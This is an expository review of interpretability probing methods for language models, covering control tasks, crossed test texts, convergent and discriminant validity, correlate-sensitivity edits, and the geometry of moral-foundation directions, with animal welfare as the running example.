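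There is also evidence that the probes do more than count words. In a test using 50 generated stories for each concept, the concept appeared in only two of a story's 32 sentences. The score from a probe on the latest token rose in those two sentences and fell afterwards, while the score from a probe on the running average of all tokens so far did not. This shows that the latest token's activation follows the recent text. It doesn't show whether the probe detects the concept or only words associated with it, because the score from a probe for ambitious-sounding words would also rise in the two sentences that contain them. A probe on the averaged embedding layer takes almost no compute to train and is a useful baseline for any set of matched pairs.

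No single kind of text pair separates animal welfare from every overlapping concept. As in the additive example, pairing animal-welfare texts with neutral texts about animals leaves disapproval in the difference of means, while pairing them with texts about cruelty to people leaves the topic of animals. The choice of second text also affects comparisons between concepts, because directions computed against the same neutral texts share half of their contrast.

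### Control tasks with random labels

As another check, Abdelwahab and colleagues trained probes on randomized labels and tested them on the real ones. Accuracy fell to about 50%. But randomizing the labels also breaks their link to vocabulary, so a probe that only detected words like "aim" would have fallen to about 50% too.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, originally used random labels to test how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the model's activations and how much from the probe's capacity to memorise. One test used part-of-speech tagging, with 45 tags, on ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can only predict them by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They call the gap between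 accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task the probe's selectivity.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real tags, but the control task shows that the nonlinear one could have memorised nearly everything. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), possibly because individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer.

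*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible model for the task simply memorises a list. Researchers still use control tasks for their original purpose, which is to discount what a probe can achieve by memorising words. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) subtracted control scores for this reason in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, which followed twelve linguistic concepts through a model's training.

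Control tasks can't distinguish animal welfare from its correlates, because random labels are unrelated to both. Suppose a probe trained on animal-welfare labels detects only animals, and gets 90% of the real labels and 50% of the random ones right. Its selectivity is the difference, 40 points, which is the same as for a probe that detects animal welfare with those accuracies. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to indicate that the activations encode the target property, but that inference fails whenever a correlate predicts the real labels.

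Shuffling a probe's training labels can test whether the probe relies on a correlate, if the shuffle preserves the correlate's relationship to the labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation taken from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe might detect only position. One control therefore shuffles the success labels among activations at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on the other.

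For animal welfare, the equivalent is to shuffle the labels among the texts about animals and, separately, among all other texts. The shuffled labels still depend on the topic, so the accuracy of a probe trained on them shows how well the topic alone predicts the labels. If the original probe is more accurate, it detects something besides the topic, though it may also use the topic.

### A crossed set of eight texts

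To find out what a probe responds to, researchers need texts in which the relevant properties occur in every combination. The set below crosses three properties: whether the affected individual is an animal, whether that individual is suffering, and whether the text expresses disapproval. The sentences differ in only three places. The other columns give the scores predicted under different hypotheses, up to an additive constant and a scale factor.

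| Text | Animal welfare | Animal topic | Suffering | Disapproval | Suffering animals | Animals plus disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Moving the dog while she was in pain was unkind. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2. Moving the dog while she was asleep was unkind. | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3. Moving the dog while she was in pain was easy. | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Moving the dog while she was asleep was easy. | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
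| 5. Moving the child while she was in pain was unkind. | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6. Moving the child while she was asleep was unkind. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7. Moving the child while she was in pain was easy. | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Moving the child while she was asleep was easy. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No two columns are the same, so the set can distinguish all six hypotheses. It can't distinguish disapproval from moral vocabulary, because "unkind" is a moral word that also expresses disapproval. Separating the two would require some texts that express disapproval without a moral word, such as "I could never have moved the dog while she was in pain." A probe that detected only writing style or unfairness would give all eight texts about the same score, since neither property varies here. A second set could vary fairness instead of suffering, for instance by saying that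 the dog got either less food than the others or the same amount.

Real probes will usually show a mixture of these patterns. Suppose that a probe gives the eight texts average scores of 2.0, 1.6, 0.9, 0.5, 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0. With a threshold of 1.25, it classifies all eight correctly. The averages nevertheless show four separate effects:

- Suffering adds 0.4 in every combination.
- An animal without disapproval adds 0.5 (texts 3 and 4 compared with 7 and 8).
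- Disapproval without an animal also adds 0.5 (texts 5 and 6 compared with 7 and 8).
- An animal and disapproval together add a further 0.6.

The last number is the interaction from the additive example, calculated once for the texts with pain and once for the texts with sleep, and then averaged:

I = ½[(s₁ − s₃ − s₅ + s₇) + (s₂ − s₄ − s₆ + s₈)]

Here s₁ is the average score for the first kind of text, and so on. In the example, I = ½(0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. So this probe detects something about the combination, but it responds almost as strongly to animals alone and to disapproval alone.

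Adding suffering as a third crossed property doesn't make the estimate of the interaction less precise. With 128 texts and a standard deviation of 0.35 in the scores within each group, the standard error is about 0.12 whether the texts form four groups of 32 or eight groups of 16. The texts can't all come from one template, though. They need different animals, acts and words of disapproval, preferably words that don't occur in the probe's training data, and some should praise kindness to animals instead of condemning unkindness.

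The eight texts still can't reveal a probe that responds whenever an animal and disapproval appear together, even if the disapproval concerns something else. Two more sentences can:

- Waking the dog to amuse the child was unkind.
- Waking the child to amuse the dog was unkind.

Only the first sentence expresses concern for an animal, but both contain the same words. Models such as Llama-3-8B don't encode word order at the embedding layer, so the two sentences have the same average activation there. The baseline that reached 87% for ambition would get exactly half of such pairs right. If a probe on a later layer gives the two sentences different scores, the difference must come from the model's processing of word order. That difference might reflect only grammar, since the dog is the object of "waking" in one sentence and of "amuse" in the other. To check, a researcher can replace "unkind"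 with "easy" in both sentences. A probe for animal welfare should then give them equal scores.

Crossed texts are also useful for training, but crossing three properties doesn't necessarily make them uncorrelated with the target concept. In the set of eight, the animal-welfare label applies to texts 1 and 2. Suffering occurs in half of the welfare texts and half of the others, so it cancels out in the difference of means. But an animal occurs in both welfare texts and only a third of the others, as does disapproval, so two-thirds of each of those components remains. Training on pairs like the two sentences about waking removes both components.

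### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists had a similar problem with personality tests. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a test should agree with other ways of measuring the same trait (convergent validity) and should not agree too closely with tests of different traits (discriminant validity). They treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method, because the way of measuring also affects the score. Researchers need at least two traits and two methods to separate these effects.

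Data on schoolchildren published by Kelley and Krey in 1934 show how badly a plausible test can perform. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only at 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Using the same method produced far more agreement than measuring the same trait. Someone who saw only the classmates' ratings could have mistaken the 0.74 for evidence that courteous children tend to be honest.

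For a probe, the method includes the source of the training texts, the prompt that generated them, the layer and the type of classifier. Suppose a researcher trains two probes for animal welfare and two for fairness, using essays for one of each pair and dialogues for the other, then correlates the four probes' scores on new texts. The correlations below are invented.

| Two probes | What they share | Correlation |
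|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare from essays, animal welfare from dialogues | concept | 0.45 |
| Animal welfare from essays, fairness from dialogues | neither | 0.30 |
| Animal welfare from essays, fairness from essays | source | 0.70 |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. First, measures of the same concept by different methods should agree substantially, and 0.45 might be high enough. Second, they should agree more than measures that share neither concept nor method, and they do, since 0.45 is higher than 0.30. Third, they should agree more than measures of different concepts made by the same method. The probes fail this requirement, because 0.45 is lower than 0.70. Fourth, the concepts should relate to one another in the same way whichever method the researcher uses.

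Meeting the first requirement provides convergent evidence, and meeting the other three provides discriminant evidence. In this example, the source of the texts affects the scores more than the concept does. If the researcher had trained both probes only on essays, the 0.70 would have looked like a measure of how closely the model associates animal welfare with fairness.

If all the unfair treatment in the new texts involves animals, even perfect probes for fairness and animal welfare will correlate, so the texts should include each concept with and without the other. Agreement between two animal-welfare probes is also weak evidence that they detect animal welfare if they share a correlate. For example, if every text about animal welfare in both datasets describes suffering, both probes might detect suffering instead.

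A related design scores every probe on every concept. The results form a table in which each row is a probe, each column is a set of texts with one concept and comparable neutral texts, and each entry is an AUROC. A selective probe has a high value for its own concept and values near 0.5 elsewhere. Values well below 0.5 also count against selectivity, because the probe's score falls when the other concept is present. If a whole row is high, the probe probably responds to something that all the concepts share, such as disapproval. If a whole column is high, the texts for that concept may differ from their neutral counterparts in some obvious way that every probe detects.

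Researchers can also split a broad concept into narrower ones and compare their directions. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for the political left and right in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*. They give the example of France's National Front, which people usually place on the far right but which supports left-leaning economic policies. They wrote about 10,000 statements on economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions, and looked for a separate left-right direction for each of these four areas in eight models. In Llama-3-8B, the correlation between the directions for economic equality, a left-wing position, and civil authority, a right-wing position, was 0.85 at layer 8 and −0.17 at layer 28.

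Hu and colleagues credit their method with disentangling the two concepts. But they used the same method at both layers, so the change seems to be a difference between the layers. They also obtained the directions in this comparison with their weakest detector, a technique that takes the main axis of variation in the activations. It averaged 84% accuracy on this model, compared with 96% for trained linear probes.

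The test on unfamiliar data is more informative. A probe trained on a single left-right axis did well on statements like those in its training data but worse on items from political questionnaires, while the probes for separate dimensions stayed accurate. This suggests that the single-axis probe had learned a mixture from the broad label that didn't carry over to new texts. The test doesn't show whether the economic probe's score would stay the same if only the civil position in a text changed.

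### Changing what is valued

"Hens need no more room than the price of eggs allows" and "Hens need more room, whatever the price of eggs" are both about animal welfare, but only the second expresses concern for animals. A probe for the topic would give the two sentences similar scores, while a probe for moral concern about animals should score the second much higher. Pairs like this keep the topic and most of the vocabulary fixed and change only what the writer values.

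*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* applies the same design to a model's own preferences. Gemma-3-27B chose between pairs of tasks, and its choices were used to estimate how much it preferred each of 10,000 tasks. A linear probe was then trained to predict these estimates from the model's activations. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.86 with the model's preferences. But the model strongly prefers mathematics and avoids harmful requests, so the probe could have succeeded by detecting topics.

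One check left a topic out of the training data and tested the probe on it. The correlation fell only slightly, to 0.82. A probe on ordinary text embeddings reached 0.35. A stricter check changed the preferences with a system prompt, an instruction that the model reads before the task. Some prompts told the model that it loved or hated cheese, cats or astronomy. For tasks about the subject named in the prompt, changes in the probe's score correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often the model chose the task. Another version compared biographies that differed in one sentence, which gave the character either an interest or a dislike. Out of 50 tasks, the probe ranked the one that matched this sentence first in 36 of 40 comparisons and second in the other four.

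The probe failed when the prompt changed the model's attitude to harm. Its predictions correlated well with the preferences of two harmless characters (0.73 and 0.74) and less well with those of a villain (0.38). For a sadist who enjoyed other people's suffering and preferred harmful requests to everything else, the correlation was −0.16. A probe trained on the villain's preferences predicted the sadist's with a correlation of 0.68, so some direction in the activations does carry them. The original probe may have failed to separate harmfulness from low preference because the two almost always occurred together in its training data. Training on more varied characters raised the average correlation across characters from 0.49 with one character in the training data to 0.67 with three, with the number of training tasks held at 2,000.

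For animal welfare, this failure matters more than the success with cheese, because the correlates that a moral probe is most likely to detect by mistake are other morally charged properties. A researcher who claims that a probe reads the model's own concern for animals would have to test it with prompts that reverse that concern, as well as prompts that change the subject. Separate steering tests are needed to show whether the direction influences what the model does.

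### Editing only the correlate

Klein tested how much probes of equal accuracy can differ in their response to a correlate. The main measure comes from editing real texts. If an edit changes only the correlate, the probe's sensitivity is

sensitivity = average change in score / average score gap between texts with and without the target

The sensitivity is 0 if the edits cause no net change in the score, and 1 if changing the correlate moves the score as far as changing the target would. Suppose a probe reads service quality from restaurant reviews, and its scores for good and bad service are 4 points apart on average. If rewriting the sentence about the food moves the score by 2.5 points, the sensitivity is 2.5/4, or about 0.63.

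The study covers four combinations of target and correlate. For the restaurant reviews, Klein used existing edits by human writers. For short biographies of surgeons and nurses, a language model swapped first names, pronouns and other gendered words. For Amazon reviews, it added or removed either negation ("doesn't work" became "fails") or references to the writer ("Would recommend" became "I would recommend"). Two language models, one of which had also written the biography and Amazon edits, then compared each original with its edit. Klein didn't tell them which text was the original or what was supposed to change. Klein kept only the edits that both models accepted, between 41% and 93% depending on the combination.

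Even an edit that changes nothing relevant can shift a score slightly, so Klein also made placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms. These edits produced a median shift of only 0.01 to 0.06 of the gap.

The activations came from seven layers of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, averaged over the tokens of each text. At each layer, Klein computed a difference of means, trained logistic-regression probes with several penalties on large weights, and fitted several versions of partial least squares, which looks for directions that vary together with the label. This made 70 probes per setting and model. In the main experiment, the target and correlate agreed in 90% of the training texts. The table gives the range of sensitivities among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, meaning that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lay between −0.01 and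 0.01.

| Target | Correlate | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative review | Negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative review | First person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

The best AUROCs were between 0.966 and 0.998, so all of these probes would have looked excellent on standard tests. On Qwen, 65 of the 70 probes for surgeons and nurses were equivalent to the best, but the most sensitive responded to gender over four times as strongly as the least sensitive. A higher AUROC also did not predict lower sensitivity, as the rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across settings and models.

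Convergent evidence would not have revealed the problem either. All the service probes with nearly the best AUROC responded properly when an edit changed the opinion of the service, by 0.84 to 1.19 times the normal gap, but their sensitivity to the food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

The two Amazon settings show that the training data matter more than how often the correlate normally accompanies the target. Negation occurs in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while writers refer to themselves about equally often in both (66% and 68%). But when Klein selected the training texts so that each correlate agreed with the target 90% of the time, the probes relied on the first person at least as much as on negation. Median sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for the first person and 0.05 to 0.06 for negation.

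When target and correlate were independent in the training data, the net effect mostly disappeared. In the biographies and both Amazon settings, sensitivity stayed within 0.08 of zero for all probes with nearly the best AUROC. The restaurant reviews were the exception, with values from 0.02 to 0.28 on Qwen. Changes in opposite directions also partly cancel in the average. When the opinion of the food changed, the scores of individual restaurant reviews typically moved by 0.25 of the gap, although the median net effect was 0.07. This is probably partly because the directions for service and food overlap, with cosine similarities between 0.65 and 0.83.

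Researchers who have labels for the correlate can choose better probes without editing any texts. Klein selected the probe with the highest AUROC on validation texts where target and correlate disagreed, rather than on all validation texts. In the three settings where the usual choice was sensitive to the correlate, this reduced sensitivity by 0.02 to 0.15 and lowered average AUROC by at most 0.012. Including probes with the correlate's direction removed among the candidates helped more, reducing sensitivity by 0.04 to 0.34 across all four settings. The restaurant probe on Qwen still responded to the food, though its sensitivity fell from 0.69 to 0.34.

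The edits are the weakest part of the study. The two models that judged them often disagreed. They accepted at most 10% of the edits in which Klein had planted a reversed opinion, but most of those with a small planted factual error. Two other models judged 12 to 22% of the accepted negation edits to be faulty, and only the restaurant reviews had human labels to check against. Klein also tested only one named correlate at a time, so a probe that passed could still depend on something else. The study covered only linear probes on two models of similar size.

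None of the four targets is a moral concept. The closest case is an additional experiment on toxic comments, where the correlate was whether a comment mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people. With correlated training data, the most accurate probes tended to score harmless comments about these groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither. But the judges rejected most of the edits, which swapped one group for another, because replacing the group in a sentence about discrimination changes the claim as well as the name. They accepted 13% of the edits in one direction and 29% in the other. Edits that replace hens with prisoners would have the same problem, so researchers would need to write many of the test texts for animal welfare from scratch.

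The restaurant reviews are probably the best guide to moral concepts among the four main settings. Opinions of service and food share a component of approval or disapproval, and so do judgments about animal welfare and fairness. If moral directions overlap to a similar degree, balanced training data will reduce an animal-welfare probe's sensitivity to unfairness but not eliminate it.

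## The angles between moral foundation directions

Klein's restaurant probes responded to opinions of the food partly because the directions for food and service overlap. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much the directions for different moral foundations overlap, using one probe per foundation at every layer of OLMo-2 1B. He repeated the analysis on the larger OLMo-2 7B and OLMoE-1B-7B, a model that sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated the 40 matched pairs per foundation from hand-written examples, and automatic filters and a language-model judge removed poor pairs.

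The paper distinguishes three possible outcomes:

- **Collapse:** the six directions nearly coincide, with an average cosine above 0.95. The model would then have one general signal for morality, and the six probes would all read it.
- **Isolation:** the directions are at right angles, with an average cosine near 0.
- **Integration:** the cosines are positive but far below 1, so the directions differ but share a component.

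"Isolation" here describes only the angles between probes, not whether a care probe ignores fairness.

### A component that all six directions share

The result was integration. These are the cosines at layer 7 of the 1B model, which average 0.26:

| | Fairness | Liberty | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Fairness | | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
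| Liberty | | | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Loyalty | | | | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Authority | | | | | 0.30 |

The average varies little between layers or models. It ranges from 0.22 to 0.27 across the layers of OLMo-2 1B, from 0.22 to 0.29 in OLMoE and from 0.19 to 0.24 in OLMo-2 7B. It changes more during training. Across 37 checkpoints from early in the 1B model's training, it rose from 0.06 before the first step to 0.34 after 5,000 steps, then fell slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000. Since the average was so low before training, the probing procedure alone doesn't produce most of the overlap.

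Suppose that each direction has one component shared by all six and one of its own, and that all these components are perpendicular to one another. A cosine of 0.26 then means that the shared component accounts for 26% of each direction's squared length. The other 74% includes whatever distinguishes care from fairness, but also chance features of the 64 training sentences. Independent noise also makes directions differ, so the six probes could in principle be noisy copies of one general moral detector.

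Reblitz-Richardson reports two other measures of the geometry, but neither settles this. Once their average is subtracted, the six directions span five dimensions, which is the maximum possible, but six random directions would too. The leading axis captures 38% of the variation among the directions, compared with 18% for random ones. However, when directions are at roughly equal angles, this figure follows from their average cosine.

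### Matched and shared neutral texts

A shared component can also come from the neutral texts. Let m₁ and m₂ be the average activations for two concepts, and n the average for one set of neutral texts used for both. The two differences of means are m₁ − n and m₂ − n. Even if m₁, m₂ and n are perpendicular and of length 1, so that the concepts have nothing in common, the cosine between the differences is

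(m₁ − n) · (m₂ − n) / (√2 · √2) = (n · n) / 2 = 0.5

Giving each concept its own matched neutral texts avoids this. Reblitz-Richardson tested both constructions with six non-moral concepts: sentiment, register (level of formality), grammaticality, tense, number and topic.

| Concepts | Neutral texts | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Six non-moral concepts | matched to each concept | 0.013 |
| Six moral foundations | matched to each foundation | 0.26 |
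| Six non-moral concepts | one shared pool of 40 | 0.53 |

The value in the third row is close to the 0.5 from the simple calculation, although these directions came from trained probes. Probes for animal welfare and fairness trained against the same neutral texts could therefore have directions with a cosine of about 0.5 even if the two concepts were unrelated in the model.

The first row is the fair comparison for the moral foundations. All six non-moral probes reached 100% accuracy at their best layer, so a failure to learn doesn't explain their near-zero cosines. When Reblitz-Richardson resampled the training pairs, the average cosine was 0.22 higher for the moral probes than for the non-moral ones (confidence interval 0.20 to 0.24).

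The main gap, which Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges, is the lack of a control for emotional charge. Moral sentences are usually emotional too, and the matched neutral sentences presumably aren't, so the component that the moral directions share could be emotion. The non-moral set can't rule this out because sentiment is its only emotional concept, and testing for a shared emotional component requires at least two. A better control would add non-moral emotional texts, such as descriptions of grief or delight, with neutral texts matched to each. If their directions also had cosines of about 0.26 with one another and with the moral directions, the shared component would probably be emotion. This matters for animal welfare because a probe that detects emotional charge would respond to a description of a hen in pain whether or not the text expresses moral concern.

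The comparison is also weak because the six foundations are all varieties of moral concern, while tense, topic and grammaticality have little in common. Directions for six sports or six kinds of weather might also share a component. A comparison with another family of related concepts would show whether 0.26 is unusual.

### How the method changes the angle

The estimates also depend on the method for computing directions. At layer 0, the directions for different foundations have an average cosine of 0.22 when computed with trained probes and 0.41 when computed as differences of means. The two methods' directions for the same foundation have a cosine of only about 0.7. Reblitz-Richardson's explanation is that the difference of means keeps more of the shared moral component.

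A third method takes the difference within each matched pair and finds the main axis along which these differences vary. It failed here, as the axis captured only 8 to 11% of the variation and its cosines with the trained probes' directions were between 0.07 and 0.26 in magnitude.

Most directions from layer 6 onwards passed the 0.8 threshold in the resampling test of stability, typically averaging 0.80 to 0.85. Earlier layers mostly fell short, at 0.74 to 0.80. Care was the least stable foundation in the 1B model, which is a drawback because animal welfare falls largely under care.

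These averages overstate how stable the directions are, because each resample draws from the same 32 pairs and so shares many of their chance features. An average of 0.82 doesn't mean that 32 new pairs would yield a direction with a cosine of 0.82 to the old one. For a difference of means in a space with many dimensions, even pure noise would average about 0.71 on this test. The figure may be different for trained probes, and the foundation probes clearly aren't pure noise, since they classify held-out sentences almost perfectly.

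### Whether the foundations form groups

Moral Foundations Theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty should resemble one another more than they resemble loyalty, authority and sanctity. At layer 7, the average cosine is 0.265 for pairs from the same group and 0.260 for pairs from different groups. No layer in any of the three models shows the predicted grouping. The significance test is nearly useless, though, because six foundations divide into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the p-value can't fall below 0.10. Reblitz-Richardson claims only to have found no evidence of the groups.

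Care and sanctity cluster together more often than any other pair, at 10 of the 1B model's 16 layers. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that both concern protecting something vulnerable. But sanctity is not the foundation closest to care at any of the three layers with published cosines (0, 7 and 15), and at layer 15 it ranks fourth of five. Care and sanctity have the lowest average cosines with the other foundations at layers 7 and 15, so they may cluster together mainly because neither is close to the rest.

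Another test clustered the 7B model's activations for the moral sentences directly, without probes. Agreement between the clusters and the foundations peaked at 0.032, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and about 0 is random. So although a probe can find the foundations when it has labels, they aren't among the main ways the activations of moral sentences differ. The clusters more likely reflect topic and wording. Reblitz-Richardson infers that they follow the shared moral component, which seems doubtful because every sentence in the test was moral, and a component present in all of them would do little to separate them.

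### Dilemmas between two foundations

Directions from dilemmas between two foundations offer a better test of whether the foundation probes found anything specific to each foundation. Reblitz-Richardson had Claude write 20 short dilemmas for each of the 15 pairs of foundations. In one dilemma between care and authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours of further pain. Each dilemma has a matched neutral text, and one probe per pair of foundations was trained to tell the dilemmas from the neutral texts. These probes averaged 94% accuracy at their best layers, but each was tested on only about four dilemmas and their matched texts.

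The directions for the two component foundations, here care and authority, define a plane. The analysis computes the share of the dilemma direction's squared length that lies in this plane and compares it with the share in planes defined by foundations not involved in the dilemma. At each dilemma type's best layer, the shares are 11.8% for its own foundations and 4.4% for the others. Choosing the best layer inflates the first figure. Averaged over all layers, the shares are 9.1% and 3.9%.

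These shares imply modest cosines. If a direction has cosine r with each of two foundations, and those foundations have cosine c with each other, its share in their plane is

2r² / (1 + c)

When c is 0.26, the averages over all layers correspond to a cosine of about 0.24 between a dilemma's direction and that of each foundation in the dilemma, and 0.16 for each foundation outside it. So the direction for a care-authority conflict is typically about as close to the care direction as the fairness direction is.

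The gap between 9.1% and 3.9% is still evidence against the six probes being noisy copies of one detector, because such copies would explain every dilemma equally well. Dilemmas that share a foundation also have more similar directions than dilemmas that don't (0.27 versus 0.20 at layer 13). This difference is small, but it appeared in all three models.

The evidence does not fully support Reblitz-Richardson's interpretation of the unexplained 88% as the model's representation of moral conflict itself. The dilemmas are short stories, while the foundation sentences are plain statements, and according to the analysis itself, this difference in style causes much of the separation between the two sets of directions. A direction learned from 16 training pairs also contains a lot of noise. The stability test doesn't rule this out, because it used a lower threshold of 0.7 for dilemmas, and pure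 noise would average about 0.72 for a difference of means from 16 pairs. Stories about a single moral violation, without a conflict, would be the natural control.

### The same foundations from other texts

If a care direction belongs to the model and not to a particular set of sentences, other texts about care should yield a similar direction. Reblitz-Richardson tested this on OLMo-2 7B with the Moral Foundations Vignettes, short scenarios that psychologists wrote and then checked by asking people which foundation each one violated. The test used the five clearest vignettes for each foundation and computed differences of means for both datasets. At layer 12, these are the cosines between the two datasets' directions for the same foundation:

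| Care | Fairness | Liberty | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

All six are well above chance, which is typically below 0.02 in this model. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the directions reflect the model's representations rather than the quirks of one dataset.

The paper doesn't compare agreement across datasets with agreement within a dataset, and that comparison is less encouraging. Directions for the same foundation from different datasets agree at 0.16 on average, while directions for different foundations from the same dataset agree at 0.41 for the original sentences and at 0.42 to 0.62 for the vignettes, depending on the layer. By this measure, the source of the texts matters more than the foundation, a pattern that Campbell and Fiske treated as a failure of discriminant validity.

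The comparison isn't entirely fair, for three reasons:

- Five vignettes give a noisy estimate of a direction.
- The 0.41 comes from layer 8 and the agreement between datasets from layer 12. This doesn't affect the comparison with the vignettes, whose average is at least 0.42 at every layer.
- The directions within a dataset share their neutral texts, which raises their cosines, as the non-moral concepts showed. It's unclear whether the two datasets shared neutral texts with each other. If they didn't, the agreement between datasets had no such boost.

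Noise alone probably doesn't explain the result. Independent noise in each foundation's direction would also lower the cosines among the six vignette directions, but those cosines are higher than the ones for the original sentences. Something all the vignettes share and the neutral texts lack, such as style, is a more likely cause of the high values than the small sample, which is Reblitz-Richardson's explanation.

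The 0.16 also needs to be compared with the cosines between different foundations across the two datasets. A general moral component would make the care direction from one dataset agree somewhat with every moral direction from the other, including fairness. The paper reports only the cosines for matching foundations. If the cosine between care from the vignettes and fairness from the original sentences were also 0.16, the test would have replicated only the shared component, not anything specific to care.

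### Why an angle depends on the inner product

Even with unlimited texts, the cosine between two directions would partly reflect a choice of measurement. An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number, and it determines lengths and angles. Ordinary cosine similarity uses the dot product. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, show that training doesn't single out this rule. Their argument concerns the last layer, where the model has a vector λ for the text so far and a vector γ for each possible next word:

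P(word | text) ∝ exp(λ · γ)

For any invertible matrix A, replacing every γ with Aγ and every λ with A⁻ᵀλ, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse, leaves the products λ · γ unchanged. The model therefore makes the same predictions and has the same training loss, but the angles between the word vectors generally change.

In a two-dimensional example, the direction from male to female words is (1, 0), the direction from English to French words is (0, 1), and the text's vector is (2, 3). The text's dot products with the two directions are 2 and 3. Suppose a matrix leaves (1, 0) in place and moves (0, 1) to (1, 1). The corresponding change turns the text's vector into (2, 1). Its dot products with the two directions are still 2 and 3, but the cosine between the directions has risen from 0 to 0.71.

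The same algebra works for probes at any layer. If we multiply the activations by A and the probes' weights by A⁻ᵀ, every score stays the same, but the angle between two probes can change. Since the six foundation directions are linearly independent, some inner product makes them all perpendicular, and under it the same probes with the same scores would count as isolated instead of integrated. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the broader point that versions of the hypothesis differ in which representations they treat as the same.

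Park and colleagues propose a principle for choosing. If two concepts can vary freely, as the language of a word and the gender of the person it refers to can, their directions should be perpendicular. They call an inner product with this property causal. Assuming that such concepts are uncorrelated across the model's vocabulary, they derive a family of candidates and use the simplest:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

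Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors. Using its inverse amounts to "whitening" the space, or rescaling it so that the word vectors vary equally in every direction.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tests a causal inner product, designed to make concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently. The test used 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, each defined by pairs of words such as "king" and "queen". Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, and the exceptions were mostly related concepts, such as two translations between languages. Ordinary cosine similarity also made most independent concepts nearly perpendicular in LLaMA-2, but the causal inner product was clearly better. For example, the direction from common to rare words had a high ordinary cosine with many concepts that can vary independently of it, and the causal inner product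 greatly reduced this overlap. In Gemma-2B, ordinary cosine similarity didn't reflect the concepts' meanings, while the causal inner product still did.

Applying the principle to moral foundations would make measuring their angles pointless. Care and fairness can vary independently, so a causal inner product would make their directions perpendicular by definition. The theory also doesn't strictly apply, because it covers only the last layer and concepts that can be flipped by changing one word. Reblitz-Richardson's probes use averaged activations from every layer, for concepts that take whole sentences to express.

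### What the theory predicts for a narrow concept

Animal welfare and moral concern can't vary freely, because one is a kind of the other. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extend the theory to such cases. They require that adding a broad concept's vector to the text's vector should not change the balance among narrower concepts. For example, adding the vector for animals should make "dog" and "parrot" more likely as the next word without favouring either:

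ℓ(animal) · (γ(dog) − γ(parrot)) = 0

If the model has vectors that meet this requirement perfectly, a narrow concept's vector is the broad concept's vector plus a perpendicular remainder. For animal welfare, this would give

ℓ(animal welfare) = ℓ(moral concern) + r

where r is perpendicular to ℓ(moral concern).

The theory therefore predicts that the two directions overlap. If r is half as long as the vector for moral concern, as in the earlier invented example of nested concepts, their cosine is 0.89. So a high cosine between an animal-welfare direction and a general moral direction doesn't show that the model lacks a more specific representation, because r, the part that separates animal welfare from other moral concerns, could be short.

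Two narrow concepts under the same broad one should overlap as well. If their remainders are perpendicular to each other and ρ times as long as the broad vector, the cosine between the two concept vectors is 1/(1 + ρ²). Reblitz-Richardson's cosine of 0.26 would correspond to remainders about 1.7 times as long as the shared moral vector. This only shows that the numbers are compatible with the theory, since they come from different layers and use a different inner product.

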